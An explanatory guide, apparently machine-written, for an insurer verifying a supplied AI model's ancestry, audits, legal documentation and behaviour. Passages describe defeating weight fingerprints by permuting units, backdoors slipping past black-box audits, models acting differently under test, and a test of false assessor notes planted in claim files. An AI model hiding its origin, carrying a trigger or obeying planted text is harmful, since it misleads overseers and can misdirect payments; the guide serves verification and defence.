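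If the vendor retrained all the weights, the difference between the old and new weights will not have a low rank, but it will usually be small. In an unrelated model, the weight in the same position could have any value.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat a check that relies on subtracting one model's weights from another's. The order of the internal units in a layer is arbitrary, so a programmer can shuffle the rows of one weight table and the columns of the next to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's. Weight-based fingerprints can instead record properties that shuffling does not change, such as the overall size of the numbers in each layer's weight tables, though heavy retraining can still blur these properties.

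Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit takes five measurements from a model's weights and combines them into one identity score using a weighted average. It compares architecture and tokenizers separately. The kit runs on an ordinary processor, and Cisco supplies a starter set of fingerprints for well-known base models.

### Comparing behaviour

A behaviour-based fingerprint records how a model responds to chosen inputs. In the simplest kind, an evaluator gives two models the same unfinished sentences and counts how often they choose the same next token. A fine-tuned model tends to match its parent more often than it matches an unrelated model.

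VAIL feeds a fixed series of tokens through a model and records the scores the model gives to every possible next token. From these scores it builds a linear approximation of the model, then keeps the sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the approximation stretches inputs in certain directions. Comparing the lists from two models gives a similarity between 0 and 1. VAIL needs the scores for every token, so it doesn't work with a service that returns only text.

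Behaviour can also be similar for reasons other than descent. Two unrelated models may have learned from the same data or the same teacher.

### Nemotron and Qwen

Chang and colleagues tested whether both kinds of fingerprint agree with documented lineage. NVIDIA's Nemotron models suited the test because, despite their shared brand, NVIDIA made some from Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models and some from its own. The researchers sorted the models by documented lineage rather than by name alone.

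VAIL and Cisco then counted how many of each Nemotron model's nearest neighbours were Qwen models. A model's nearest neighbours are the models in a catalogue with the most similar fingerprints. VAIL used the 100 nearest in a catalogue of 1,159 models, and Cisco used the 15 nearest in a catalogue of 184. The table gives the average share of Qwen neighbours, with the range across individual models in brackets.

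| Documented base | Nemotron models (VAIL) | Qwen share (VAIL) | Nemotron models (Cisco) | Qwen share (Cisco) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 27 | 28.1% (0–54%) | 22 | 20.9% (7–33%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 10 | 20.4% (1–38%) | 9 | 11.9% (7–33%) |
| Llama | 9 | 3.9% (0–18%) | 6 | 0.0% (0–0%) |
| Whole catalogue | | 14.9% | | 12.0% |

The bottom row is the base rate, which is the share to expect if fingerprints had nothing to do with ancestry. In VAIL's catalogue, a random set of 100 neighbours would include about 15 Qwen models. The Nemotron models built on Qwen had about 28. The researchers call the ratio enrichment:

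28.1% ÷ 14.9% = 1.89.

Qwen models were therefore 1.89 times as common among these neighbours as in the whole catalogue, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.53 to 2.24. Cisco's figure was 1.74. With VAIL's method, the figure was exactly 1.00 for Google's models, which have no documented Qwen ancestry, and 0.15 for Meta's.

Both methods also put the three groups in the expected order. To see how often this would happen by chance, the researchers shuffled the models among the groups 100,000 times. Judging by the p-values they report, none of the shuffles matched the real ordering in Cisco's data and only one did in VAIL's.

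This is good evidence about the groups but very weak evidence about any one model. In Cisco's results, scores ranged from 7% to 33% both for models built on Qwen and for models built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a Nemotron model of unknown origin that scored 20% could belong to either group. One of the models built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours in VAIL's catalogue. A low share of Qwen neighbours is not strong evidence against Qwen ancestry, because the neighbours can include other Nemotron models that descend from Qwen but carry NVIDIA's name.

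In the middle row, Nemotron models with NVIDIA's own weights had about the expected number of Qwen neighbours by Cisco's measure, but more than expected by VAIL's. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate synthetic training data, so VAIL may be detecting Qwen's influence on models that do not descend from it. Chang and colleagues offer this as one possibility, but say their data cannot distinguish it from the effect of differences between the two catalogues. They also caution that several of the models come from the same development series, so the results rest on fewer independent cases than the number of models.

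### A list of likely ancestors

The insurer needs a method that gives an answer for one model. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, 2026) start with a list of candidate base models and try to identify every true ancestor on it, while limiting the chance of missing one.

Suppose the insurer has five candidates and 100,000 unfinished sentences. The claims model picks the same next token as candidate A for 71% of the sentences, and the same as each of the others for about 44%. To test whether chance could explain A's lead, the method shuffles the results among the five candidates for each sentence, and repeats this many times. If A's lead is larger than nearly all the leads that shuffling produces, the method adds A to the set of likely ancestors. It then tests the remaining four in the same way. None of them stands out, so it stops with only A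 in the set.

If the user sets the error rate at 5%, the theorem guarantees that, in the limit of many sentences, the set will include every true ancestor on the list with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee requires that the sentences be independent and that two equally close candidates not always give the same result.

The proof makes a stronger assumption, that the true ancestors are the candidates with the smallest average distance from the model. This need not be true. Qiu and colleagues themselves found that similarity falls with each generation, so a grandparent is usually further away than a parent, and the proof does not strictly cover it. A close cousin of the real parent could also be the nearest candidate. The guarantee does not help if the true ancestor is missing from the list.

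In tests by Qiu and colleagues, when a list of 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method found both 96% of the time and returned 2.1 models on average. On a separate set of 100 pairs, the better of its two versions judged 97% correctly. That version compares the meanings of the predicted tokens instead of checking whether they are identical, and it worked better on grandparents.

The main test used 455 small models, with up to about 3 billion weights, and took the links between them from the fine-tuning field that uploaders fill in on Hugging Face. It therefore did not cover quantized or merged models as such. It also included too few three-generation chains to test, while some lineages in IBM's Granite family are five generations deep. Longer candidate lists caused some errors with direct parents because they were more likely to include a similar model from the parent's own family.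 The method needed from about 15,000 to 70,000 sentences to reach its promised rate.

### Shared mistakes

Scholars use shared copying errors to work out which manuscript was copied from which. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this idea to language models. The method requires next-token scores from the suspected parent but only ordinary text from the suspected descendant, so it could work on a hosted service.

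Stemma starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from a public exam set. It puts each question to the suspected parent four times, with the options in a different order each time. It keeps questions on which the parent usually picks the same wrong answer, and by a clear margin, while an unrelated model seldom makes that mistake. The best 40 become the fingerprint. The suspected descendant then answers all 40 in each of the four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's mistakes.

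The choice of questions affects how clearly a descendant can be told apart from an unrelated model. With 40 random questions, a fine-tuned descendant of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its parent on 32, and an unrelated Qwen model agreed on 21. With the 40 selected questions, the descendant agreed on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

The main test of Stemma used 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, including fine-tunes, adapters, merges, quantized copies and distilled models. These formed 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. Stemma scored a related pair higher than an unrelated pair 96.7% of the time. With the threshold set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs matched by mistake, it recognised 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). The best of four rival methods recognised 19.4%. Much of that gap came from differences in how people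 format requests to base models and chat models. When every model received plain text, one rival recognised 81.6%, against Stemma's 89.8%.

Stemma also worked when the researchers changed the suspect model's standing instructions, made it play a role, gave it retrieved documents or altered how randomly it chose words. In a test that included these changes, Stemma identified 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-match rate. This result matters for hosted models because their providers routinely make such changes.

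The test on distilled models does not show that Stemma can identify a model's teacher. It counted each distilled model as part of the family of the base whose weights it started from, not its teacher's family. For example, one Mistral model was, judging by its name, distilled from a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, and the correct answer for it was Mistral.

The method also assumes that nobody is trying to evade it. Its questions come from a public collection, so a provider could train a model to answer them differently. The method is unsuitable for models that cannot reliably handle multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for an accusation.

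### Testing the vendor's claim

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 95% chance that its vendor has named the right base, and runs Stemma to check. Out of 1,000 such claims, 950 would be true and 50 false. At the rates from the main test, 834 of the true claims would produce a match, and fewer than one of the false ones would. A match would therefore make the insurer almost certain. Without a match, the claim would still have a 70% chance of being true, because 116 true claims and about 50 false ones would fail to match. The insurer should then ask the vendor for an explanation before drawing any conclusion.

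These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the threshold on the same pairs they used to measure accuracy. Also, when a vendor names the wrong base model, the real one may be a close relative, which is harder to distinguish from the named model than a random model would be.

Identifying an unknown base model is even harder. If the insurer compared its model with 100 candidates, including the true parent, it should expect about one false match alongside the real one, so the search would give it a short list to investigate.

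The insurer holds the claims model's weights and can download the named base model, so it can subtract one set of weights from the other. This is a better check than a behavioural test, and a clear result would meet Cisco's standard for checking the weights.

The insurer can't access the coding agent's weights. It could build a Stemma fingerprint for each open model it suspects, but the largest model in Stemma's tests had 14 billion weights. Kimi K2.5 is about 74 times that size, and Cursor then trained it much further. If the insurer's provider had done something similar, a failure to match would be very weak evidence that the agent descends from a different model. The insurer would have to ask the provider which model it started from and get the answer in writing.

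## Getting evidence from the supplier

The insurer can ask its suppliers for more than a written answer about the base model. Vendors are more likely to offer a model card, a page of test scores or a certificate. These can be genuine and still contain little information about the model the insurer will run, usually because they describe the base model or the vendor's internal procedures.

### What each kind of evidence proves

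The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much they can reveal about the claims model's behaviour, with the strongest first.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Access they had | Which model it covers | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | An independent firm, which the supplier usually pays | Anything from outputs alone to weights, training records and staff | Usually a developer's main model; a derivative only if someone orders an audit of it | How the model behaved in the auditor's tests, and sometimes whether the supplier's account is true |
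| Test results | The supplier | Full | Whichever model the supplier tested, which may be the parent | Behaviour on those tests, which the insurer may be able to repeat |
| Model card or system card | The developer | Full | One release, often the parent | What the developer found and chose to publish |
| ISO 42001 certificate or SOC 2 report | A certification body or accounting firm | Policies, records and staff, but seldom the model | No particular model | That the supplier follows certain procedures |
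| Warranty | The supplier | Full, but it need not have tested anything | Whichever model the contract names | Nothing about behaviour, but it settles who pays if a statement is false |

A system card is a longer version of a model card that describes how a developer tested a model together with the filters and instructions around it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major release. Few outsiders could run tests as thorough, but the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact test conditions or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. The developer also tests the model before the vendor fine-tunes it, so the refusal rates in the card may not hold for the claims model.

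Test results are more useful if the vendor tested the fine-tuned derivative itself. The insurer should ask for the digest of the files tested, the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring method. It can then rerun a sample and compare the scores. It should also ask whether any test claims were among the fine-tuning examples, because a model can score well on claims it has memorised.

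ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body reads the supplier's policies, interviews staff and checks that the supplier assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and keeps records as the standard requires. A SOC 2 report is written by an accounting firm and mainly covers information security. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period of months.

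Suppose the vendor's example letters came from an office that underpaid claims. An ISO auditor would check that the vendor has a procedure for assessing data quality and that somebody followed it, but would probably not read the letters. A SOC 2 auditor would check who could log in to the training server, which is useful because a signature doesn't reveal tampering that happened before signing. The insurer should also read the stated scope of the ISO certificate or SOC 2 report, which might exclude the team that made its model or cover only a period before the model existed.

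### What EU law gives a company that builds on a model

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to give certain information to companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems. Developers of older models have until August 2027.

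Annex XII of the act lists the documentation's minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the licence, the largest input the model accepts, and the type and origin of the training data. The documentation must also give readers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but the annex does not list test results.

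The insurer built its claims agent around a model, so it is probably entitled to this information about that model. It bought its coding agent as a finished product, so the documentation for the underlying model is for the company that built the product. If the same company made both the model and the product, this rule gives no outsider a right to the documentation.

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation if they publish the weights and basic information about the architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this category.

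The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to complete a standard form, which marks the items meant for downstream companies. They also agree to answer justified requests for further information, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta declined. Signing does not prove compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, though providers can rely on an approved code to show how they comply.

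That regulation, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change the duties on general-purpose models, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that it neither suspends nor defers them. The European Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. A company that builds on a model can complain to the Commission's AI Office if the provider breaks the rules.

The amendments did delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. For the uses listed in Annex III of the act, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not settling a broken-window claim. If the insurer used its claims model to price health policies, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a written agreement with its suppliers on the information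 and technical access it requires, though that rule is also delayed. A system in use before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and replacing the model might well count as such a change.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The vendor modified a base model to make the claims model, but this does not necessarily make it the provider of a new model, with a duty to give the insurer documentation. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission took the view that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

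A standard estimate of the computing used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Suppose the vendor fine-tuned all 14 billion weights on 100 million tokens, or roughly 250,000 letters. That took

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (100 × 10⁶) = 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

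If the developer trained the base on 15 trillion tokens, that took

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.26 × 10²⁴ operations.

A third of this is 4.2 × 10²³, about 50,000 times the computing the vendor used. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the vendor would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold. If the vendor could not find out or estimate the base model's figure, the guidelines would use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations instead, and the fine-tune would still fall short by a factor of about 4,000.

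Some derivative models exceed the threshold. A Cursor vice-president estimated that only a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 went into its base model. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much computing as the base model did, or nine times the threshold.

A high threshold makes sense because computing is fairly easy to estimate and a low threshold would have imposed paperwork on thousands of hobbyists and small firms. But computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, ten examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals. Training a model the size of the insurer's on ten examples of 200 tokens each, repeated five times, would take 8.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. The threshold is half a billion times higher. A merge can change a model's behaviour without using any of the computing that the test counts.

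The general-purpose model rules don't require anyone to document an ordinary fine-tune, which is the last and least visible step in building the model. The base model's developer documents the base model, or publishes little more than a training summary if the open-source exemption applies. The vendor is not a model provider. If the vendor had crossed the threshold, it would have had to document only its own modification, which is the information the insurer lacks.

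### The White House accord

US federal law gives the insurer no comparable right to documentation. The main federal initiative is a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September 2026, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

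The accord had no deadlines until the White House published them in December. Stan lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

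None of these five commitments provides for a report to customers, so the insurer might never see the results of even an excellent audit. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline. If the coding agent runs on a signatory's model, the insurer should ask the provider to share the auditor's report, or at least a summary with the scope and the level of access, because knowing that an external auditor exists tells the insurer little without the scope.

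The accord is even less useful for the claims model, because the vendor did not sign it and an audit of the base's developer would not normally cover what the vendor did afterwards. State law doesn't help here either. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 80 times the figure for the claims model's base.

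### Grading audits by how far the auditor can see

An "audit" can mean anything from two weeks of prompting a model to several years of work inside the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these audits. They designed the scale for the most capable models and their developers, but it is also useful for interpreting any audit a supplier offers.

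| Level | Typical length and cost | Access | What a clean result could mean | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Outputs from several versions, next-token scores, some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Skills that take sophisticated prompting to reveal; any deliberate concealment |
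| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data and any process the auditor wants to see | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools |
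| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues admit that the cost estimates are loose. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so the result is closer to a second opinion than to verification.

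They also describe ways an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. One is "portfolio blindness". A company may run dozens of models, including fine-tunes for particular customers, and an auditor who examines only the flagship may miss a riskier one. The insurer is in almost the same situation, but a company other than the base developer made its fine-tune, so even an audit of the developer's whole portfolio would miss it.

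Audit findings can also go out of date through "configuration drift", in which the weights stay the same but someone relaxes a filter, changes the standing instructions or connects a new tool. An auditor who tested the coding agent in March, when it had no internet access, has learned little about how it behaves in June with access. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those stop being true. The insurer can apply the same rule to any report it receives by recording the model version, filters and tools the auditor tested, and discarding the conclusion when one of them changes.

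An AAL-1 audit of the claims model would be expensive for one customer. If the vendor sold the same model to 30 insurers and they split the bill, each would pay a much more realistic $10,000 to $20,000. They can share an audit only if they all receive the same files, because a version fine-tuned for one insurer needs its own tests. Splitting the bill also makes the auditor less dependent on the vendor. Brundage and colleagues think that at AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company should pay.

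### Whether an auditor needs to see inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs can't examine it properly. Such an auditor learns only how the model responds to the inputs tested, so a model with a backdoor will pass unless one of those inputs happens to contain the trigger. With access to the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model hardest towards a bad answer, study the model's internal activity, and fine-tune a copy to see whether it can do tasks that the original refuses.

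"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also argues for outside-the-box access, meaning access to the training data, code, internal test results and other records of how the developer made and deployed the model. These records can show an auditor where to look when even ten thousand random prompts might not. For example, if the claims model's auditor learned that every example letter came from one regional office, they would know to check that office's payment record.

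*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because querying a system produces concrete evidence about that system, works whatever its design, and carries fewer risks than handing over the weights. It also argues that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tested the same configuration that customers use and the model does not behave differently under test.

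The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests, because an auditor can need black-box tests and still find them insufficient. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when deeper access is necessary. Suppliers mainly object that deeper access exposes their weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep that risk small. For example, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. A harder objection is that white-box methods are still unreliable, so auditors with more access will not necessarily learn more.

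The insurer already holds the claims model's weights, so it could give an auditor white-box access without asking anybody, if the licence allows it. It lacks outside-the-box access, which only the vendor can provide, so it should use its bargaining power to get training records rather than another round of outside tests. The insurer has neither kind of access to the coding agent. The most it can realistically ask is that an independent auditor with deeper access report the scope and result of its audit.

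### How banks treat models they buy

Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A vendor may sell a bank a model that predicts which borrowers will default, but refuse to disclose how it works. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 that covers such models. The agencies told banks to get evidence from the vendor about the model's design, test results and limitations, and then to validate their own use of it. If the vendor kept its code secret, banks were to rely more on varying the inputs to see how the results changed, and on comparing the results with those of other models. The agencies also told banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to plan for the vendor going out of business.

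In April 2026, the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which acknowledges that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology but applies the same principles anyway. The bank should still understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, have someone inside or outside the bank validate it, and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. At the insurer, this would rule out leaving the decision to the manager who chose the vendor.

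However, the new guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Its expectations for vendor models are also more streamlined than in 2011, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Most importantly, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover models like the insurer's, although a bank is still supposed to find suitable controls for them. In July, the consulting firm CRA (2026) reported that the agencies planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

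The OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners in November. It suggests they judge an AI system by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank has transferred to it and how much human oversight it has, rather than by its sophistication. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists a system's provenance and the scope of its permissions among the factors a bank may weigh. The framework creates no enforceable standards and does not bind insurers.

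The older principle of validating one's own use of a model applies well to AI models, because it doesn't depend on the vendor's candour. Comparing outputs with outcomes is harder. A bank eventually learns whether its model was right by seeing which borrowers default. An insurer may never learn that its agent paid the wrong amount for a broken window, because customers seldom complain about being overpaid and may never find out they were underpaid. The insurer would have to create its own basis for comparison, for example by having experienced handlers reassess a random sample of settled claims without seeing the agent's figure.

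### What to put in the contract

The law doesn't oblige the supplier to describe its fine-tune, so the insurer has to get the description by contract, ideally before agreeing a price. The right-hand column gives the next best option if the supplier refuses.

| Term | Why the insurer wants it | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Names and digests of the base model and every later version, with a model bill of materials | It can act on news of a flaw in an ancestor | Compare the weights with likely bases and record the ancestry as unresolved |
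| Names of any models that wrote or scored training examples | Traits can pass through such data | Assume that another model wrote them |
| Results of tests on the exact files delivered | Results for the parent may not apply | Allow more time and money for its own tests |
| Permission to inspect, attack and fine-tune the model for testing | Some licences restrict this | Prefer another model, because this one will stay unexamined |
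| For a hosted model, a fixed version and notice before any change | An unannounced update could invalidate earlier tests | Test the service more often and give the agent fewer permissions |
| Prompt notice of security incidents and newly found flaws | The vendor may hear of a fault from another customer first | Follow public reports on the base and its other derivatives |
| A warranty of specific facts, with a realistic limit on liability | The vendor shares the cost if it was wrong | Cut the agent's daily budget to a loss the insurer can bear |

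It is better for the vendor to warrant specific claims that are clearly true or false than to warrant that the model is "safe" or "free of bias", because in a dispute both sides would hire experts to argue over what those words mean. For example, the vendor could state that it started from the base model with a given digest, trained on letters from four named offices, did not deliberately remove any safeguards, and knows of no hidden trigger. Most vendors could sign these statements honestly. If a vendor hesitates over one of them, the insurer knows where to ask more questions.

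The limit on liability often matters more than the wording of the warranty. Suppose the vendor charges 200,000 euros a year and limits its liability to one year's fees. If the claims agent has a daily budget of 50,000 euros, a fault that wasted the whole budget every day would reach the limit in four days. The insurer would bear every later loss, as well as anything the vendor couldn't afford to pay. It should therefore keep its own financial limits on the agent even with a generous warranty.

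An insurer in the EU has some legal support when it asks for these terms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most financial firms since January 2025, requires their contracts with technology suppliers to cover matters such as service levels, help with incidents and termination. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier. A hosted coding service would probably fall under the act, but a one-off purchase of model weights might not.

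A large provider of hosted models may refuse to negotiate with a medium-sized insurer. The insurer can then accept the standard terms and keep the coding agent away from its most sensitive systems, or buy the same model through a platform that offers better terms. The provider may simply not want to write separate terms for each customer, so a refusal doesn't prove that something is wrong with the model. After a refusal, though, the insurer should approve the agent only for work where it could tolerate an unexpected problem.

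For the claims model, a stronger alternative is for the insurer to do the fine-tuning itself. The 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations would take about six hours on one data-centre chip running at 400 trillion operations a second, though in practice the job would need several chips to provide enough memory. The expensive part is choosing and checking the example letters, and the insurer has plenty of its own. It would start from a signed copy of the base model, know every example used in the fine-tuning, and remain far below the EU threshold for becoming a model provider, although the fine-tuned model would still inherit whatever is in the base.

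## Testing how the model behaves

The vendor can test the claims model on claims of its own, but only the insurer can test it with the instructions, tools and files that the insurer's agent will use. The insurer would have to run these tests even if it had fine-tuned the model itself. Tests are good at finding common faults, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that rare faults are absent, and the insurer needs to know how much weaker before relying on it.

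### Tests built from the agent's permissions

The agent's permissions are the best guide to what to test. For each permission, the insurer asks how a badly behaved model could misuse it, then writes tests that would reveal that misuse.

| Permission | Possible harm | Test | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve payments | The agent pays the wrong amount | Settled claims for which two handlers agree on the right figure | A program compares the figures |
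| Approve payments | The agent obeys text planted in a file | The same claims with a false assessor's note added | A program checks whether the figure moved |
| Refuse claims | The agent refuses a valid claim | Valid claims with untidy paperwork | A program counts the refusals |
| Write to customers | A letter reveals an investigator's suspicions | Files that contain an investigator's private notes | A handler reads the letters |
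| Read files and write to customers | The agent invents a missing document | Files with the repair invoice removed | A handler checks whether the agent asked for the invoice |

Old claims make better tests than invented ones because they contain blurred scans, contradictory dates and long accounts of minor damage. The insurer should use claims that the vendor has never had, so that the model cannot have memorised them. The insurer should also write down what counts as a failure before seeing any results.

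The agent needs its usual tools during the tests, but with a simulated payments system that accepts the same requests and moves no money. Testers should run each claim several times, because if the model mishandles a claim one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem.

### Running the derivative beside its parent

The insurer can run the same tests on the public base model, with the same prompts, tools and settings, to find out what the vendor's fine-tuning changed. Suppose it uses 2,000 claims. Both models get the same 1,870 claims right and the same 40 wrong. Another 60 are wrong only in the fine-tuned model, and 30 are wrong only in the base model. The fine-tuned model's error rate is therefore 5%, and the base model's is 3.5%.

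To judge whether this gap could be luck, the insurer needs only the 90 claims on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the models were equally accurate, each of those claims would be as likely to favor one as the other. The expected split is 45 each, with a standard deviation of √90 ÷ 2, or about 4.7. A count of 60 is more than three standard deviations above that, and a difference that large would occur by chance about once in 500 comparisons. This method, called McNemar's test, is more sensitive than comparing error rates from separate sets of claims, because both models are tested on the same easy and hard claims.

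Handlers should then read those 60 claims. If most involve water damage, the insurer has a precise question for the vendor.

The comparison can't reveal a fault that both models share, such as a backdoor in the base, so the insurer still needs the handlers' figures as an independent standard. The parent may also do badly for a trivial reason, such as never having learned the agent's tool-call format. The insurer has no parent to run for the coding agent, but it could compare the agent's results with the agent's earlier ones or with a rival product's on the same programming tasks.

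### What a clean result proves

Suppose the claims model pays the wrong person in a fraction p of requests. If the tests are independent, the chance that one test is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

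n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model pays the right person in all 3,000 tests, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is no higher than 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 50,000 requests a day, it could still pay the wrong person up to 50 times a day on average.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 50,000 requests |
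|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

The second row means that a model with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, or it may be one in 100,000, as with the fault imagined at the start, which 3,000 tests would have only a 3% chance of catching.

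The insurer can easily run 150,000 tests, which amount to three days of the agent's normal work on the insurer's own servers. Having people score them at five minutes each would take 12,500 hours, or about seven years of one handler's time. So the insurer can get a tight bound only for failures that a program can detect, such as a payment to an account that isn't in the claim file. For failures such as a letter that hints at an investigator's suspicions, it may have to settle for a few thousand tests and an upper bound of dozens of failures a day.

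With one failure in 3,000 tests, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, or 79 failures a day instead of 50. If the insurer then corrected the agent's instructions and reran the same 3,000 claims without a failure, this would not restore the bound of 50, because someone wrote the correction with those claims in mind. The insurer would need to test the agent on new claims.

The scoring also has to be reliable. If the scoring program misses one failure in five, the upper bound after 3,000 clean tests rises from 50 failures a day to about 63.

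Independence is the easiest condition to break without noticing. Suppose an engineer makes 3,000 tests by changing the names and dates in 30 old claims a hundred times each. If the model handles all hundred versions of a claim alike, the insurer has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is nearly 10%. In its AI 800-3 guidance, NIST argues that evaluations of language models are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results. Writing down the assumption used here, that every test is a separate random draw from the agent's future work, would probably have been enough to make the engineer notice the problem.

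### Forecasting faults too rare to see

A test normally records only whether the model failed. But a request that produced a good answer may have come close to producing a bad one, and such near misses help predict rarer failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use them to forecast what will happen over far more requests than anyone has tested.

They give each request an elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Most requests have a tiny one. The forecast depends on the largest, because the riskiest requests are likely to cause the first failures. As the number of requests n grows, the largest elicitation probability grows in a regular way, roughly

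−log₁₀(largest probability) = C / nᵃ,

where C and a are constants that the evaluator estimates from the test results. The reasoning comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

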